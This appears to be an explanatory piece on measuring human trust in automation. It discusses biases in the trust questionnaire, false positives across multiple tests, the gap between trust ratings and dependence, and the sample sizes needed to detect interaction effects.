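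If trust and distrust are separate, an operator could lose trust in the coffee machine without distrusting it. She would no longer expect it to follow her commands, but she would not think it deceptive or dangerous. That seems a sensible reaction to a harmless machine that often fails to respond to commands.

### Ratings that start too high

Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that the original scale is skewed towards positive ratings. This may be partly because all five statements about distrust come first. Someone who has just denied that a system is deceptive, underhanded and harmful may be inclined to keep rating it favourably.

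A bias that adds the same amount to every rating doesn't affect an interaction, because subtracting one rating from another cancels it out. The bias does matter if it pushes ratings to the top of the scale. In this invented example, the bias adds 1.5 points to each rating, but no rating can go above 7.

| | Sparse display: reliable / unreliable | Fuller display: reliable / unreliable | Interaction |
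|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings without bias | 6.0 / 5.0 | 5.5 / 4.5 | 0 |
| Ratings with bias | 7.0 / 6.5 | 7.0 / 6.0 | +0.5 |

Without the bias, the fuller display lowers trust equally in both machines, but with it the display seems to lower trust only in the unreliable one, as in the coffee experiment. Average ratings seldom reach the top of a scale, but the bias still has a smaller effect whenever some people have no room to rate the reliable machine any higher. Plotting the individual ratings would show whether many were at or near 7.

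### An interaction on part of one scale

The interaction Kaltenbach and Dolgov reported was on the seven positive statements, so it need not contradict the weaker results on the full scale. If the positive statements showed an interaction of 12 points on a 100-point scale and the distrust statements showed none, the full scale would show one of 7 points, which is harder to detect. The full scale would show no interaction only if the distrust statements had one of almost 17 points in the opposite direction.

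A more serious worry is that researchers who look at several outcomes have several chances to find something by luck. At the usual threshold, a test of an effect that does not exist has a 5% chance of being significant. For k independent tests:

Chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95^k

Testing the interaction on the full scale, its positive statements and the Human-Computer Trust Scale gives a 14% chance of at least one false positive. A separate test of the distrust statements would raise the chance to 19%, and also testing the five topics of the Human-Computer Trust Scale would raise it to 37%. These figures are upper limits because the tests overlap. For example, seven of the full scale's twelve statements are the positive ones, so the full-scale and positive-statement scores partly rise and fall together.

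A simple correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. With four tests, a threshold of .05 becomes .0125, so an interaction with a p of .004 would pass but one with a p of .04 would not.

Researchers could have explained a chance interaction in either direction, so the fact that this one makes sense offers little reassurance that it is real. Had it gone the other way, they could have argued that an operator who understands a machine's advice cares less about its poor record.

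The best remedy is to choose the statements and predict the direction before collecting new data. Lehman tested such a prediction, but with displays that explained the aid's advice instead of showing its record.

### Why ratings and behaviour diverge

Even a perfect trust questionnaire would not show how much operators depend on automation. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, reviewed studies that measured both and found that people who trusted automation more did not necessarily depend on it more. In experiments that varied reliability, greater reliability raised trust ratings about twice as much as it raised dependence. For example, if it raised trust by 20 points on a 100-point scale, one would expect people to depend on the automation only about 10 percentage points more often.

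*The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use* (Patton, 2023) includes an earlier version of the review, which gives the individual correlations between trust and dependence. They averaged .15, so differences in trust accounted for only about 2% of the differences in dependence. They ranged from −.23 to .71, but the highest came from an experiment with six people.

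The average may be low partly because people use rating scales differently. One operator may give a 5 where another with the same level of trust gives a 7. Each operator's dependence on the automation could then closely follow their own trust, even if the correlation across operators is low.

Another reason is that trust and dependence should not always change together. Suppose an operator has to choose between two answers, is right 60% of the time by herself, and cannot check a machine's advice. She should depend fully on a machine that is right 65% of the time and on one that is right 95% of the time, but she should trust the second much more. If she can check every answer perfectly, she should accept 65% of the first machine's advice and 95% of the second's. A difference in dependence therefore reflects how easily operators can check the advice as well as how much they trust it.

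Trust ratings match what people say they will do much more closely than what they actually do. McGrath and colleagues asked people whether they would follow an AI system's recommendations. Trust ratings, together with information about the person and the system, explained more than 70% of the variation in the answers. But participants rated their trust and stated their intentions in one sitting, after only reading a description of the system, and never had to follow a recommendation and face the consequences.

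Trust and reliance can also recover at different rates. Calhoun, Bobko and colleagues (2019) had people identify suspected insurgents with an automated aid that became less reliable in the middle third of the task. Trust fell and rose with the aid's reliability, but reliance, which meant changing one's first answer to agree with the aid, did not recover. Perhaps participants had become better at the task by then and saw less need to change their answers.

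Rittenberg and colleagues found nearly the reverse. Participants' trust kept falling as the aid improved, although they seemed to be using its advice. Measuring only trust would have misled a researcher in both experiments, though in opposite ways.

Calhoun and Bobko's experiment also shows that perceived transparency can matter more than a display's actual transparency. Showing participants more of the aid's processing had inconsistent effects on trust, but participants who thought the aid was more transparent trusted it more (r = .464), largely because they also thought it was more capable. Someone who already likes an aid may describe it as clear, capable and trustworthy without having learned much from its display. Similarly, in Gegoff and colleagues' vehicle task, people who found the Recommender more usable tended to trust it more.

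In the coffee experiment, operators had to use the machine whatever they thought of it, so measuring their dependence on it would have shown little about their trust. Other behaviour could still have been informative, since an operator who expects commands to fail might watch the temperature more closely after giving one, or repeat it sooner.

Patton suggests that monitoring may be the best behavioural measure of trust. The average correlation between trust and monitoring was −.31, meaning that people who trusted a machine more tended to look at it less. The evidence is thin because the average comes from three correlations, two from the same 35 people and the third from six people.

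### How many people an interaction needs

An interaction is harder to detect than an ordinary difference because it combines four uncertain averages. Suppose each of the four combinations has its own group of n people, and ratings within each group have a standard deviation of σ. The standard error of each average is σ/√n. The interaction adds and subtracts all four averages, so its variance is four times as large, and:

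Standard error of the interaction = 2σ / √n

With 48 people per group, as in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, the standard error of the interaction is 0.29σ. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real effect. At the 5% threshold, this requires the true effect to be about 2.8 times its standard error, so the interaction would have to be about 0.8σ.

The effect of reliability averaged over both displays has half the standard error of the interaction between reliability and display. The same experiment could therefore detect an average effect of 0.4σ, but it would need four times as many people to detect an interaction of that size.

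| True interaction | Power with 48 people per group | People per group for 80% power | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8σ | 79% | 50 | 200 |
| 0.6σ | 55% | 88 | 352 |
| 0.4σ | 28% | 197 | 788 |
| 0.2σ | 11% | 785 | 3,140 |

The two reliability effects on trust in Gegoff and colleagues' experiment were 1.07 and 1.27 standard deviations, a difference of 0.2 in the same direction as the coffee result. The margin of error on that difference is about 0.6 either way, so the true interaction could plausibly be anywhere from −0.4 to +0.8. The experiment gives good evidence that reliability affected trust with both displays, but the estimates are too imprecise to show whether the effect was the same size.

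Masking would probably have produced an interaction within that range. In the earlier masking example, a record of past errors with no other feedback led to an interaction of about 0.4 points on Gegoff and colleagues' five-point scale. Ratings at each level of reliability had a standard deviation of about 0.72 points, so the interaction was about 0.56 standard deviations. An experiment with 48 people per group would have about a 50% chance of detecting it. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 100 people per group.

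The range does exclude a very large interaction. Lehman took a partial eta squared of 0.06 from the coffee experiment. With four independent groups, that value would mean that the two reliability effects differ by one standard deviation. If the coffee interaction was that large, the vehicle task did not produce a comparable one.

The original estimate may also have been too high. With 20 people per group, an estimated interaction must be at least 0.88σ to be significant. If the true interaction is 0.5σ, any experiment of that size that detects it will overestimate it by at least three quarters. In that case, a researcher who uses the published figure to choose the sample size for a replication will recruit too few people.

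Having the same people use both displays can make an experiment much more sensitive, because each person serves as her own comparison. If ratings of the two displays have a correlation of ρ, and different people use the reliable and unreliable machines, with n people at each level of reliability, then:

Standard error of the interaction = 2σ × √[(1 − ρ) / n]

With 30 people at each level and an assumed correlation of 0.75, the standard error is 0.18σ. Gegoff and colleagues' experiment had three times as many people but a larger standard error. Lehman's experiment had roughly the 30-per-level design, so it may have been more sensitive than one would expect with 61 students.

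But this design is a poor choice for testing masking, because an operator who has seen a log of the machine's failures will remember them when she goes back to the sparse display. Giving everyone the sparse display first would avoid that, but any difference between the displays could then be due to practice or to having used the machine for longer.
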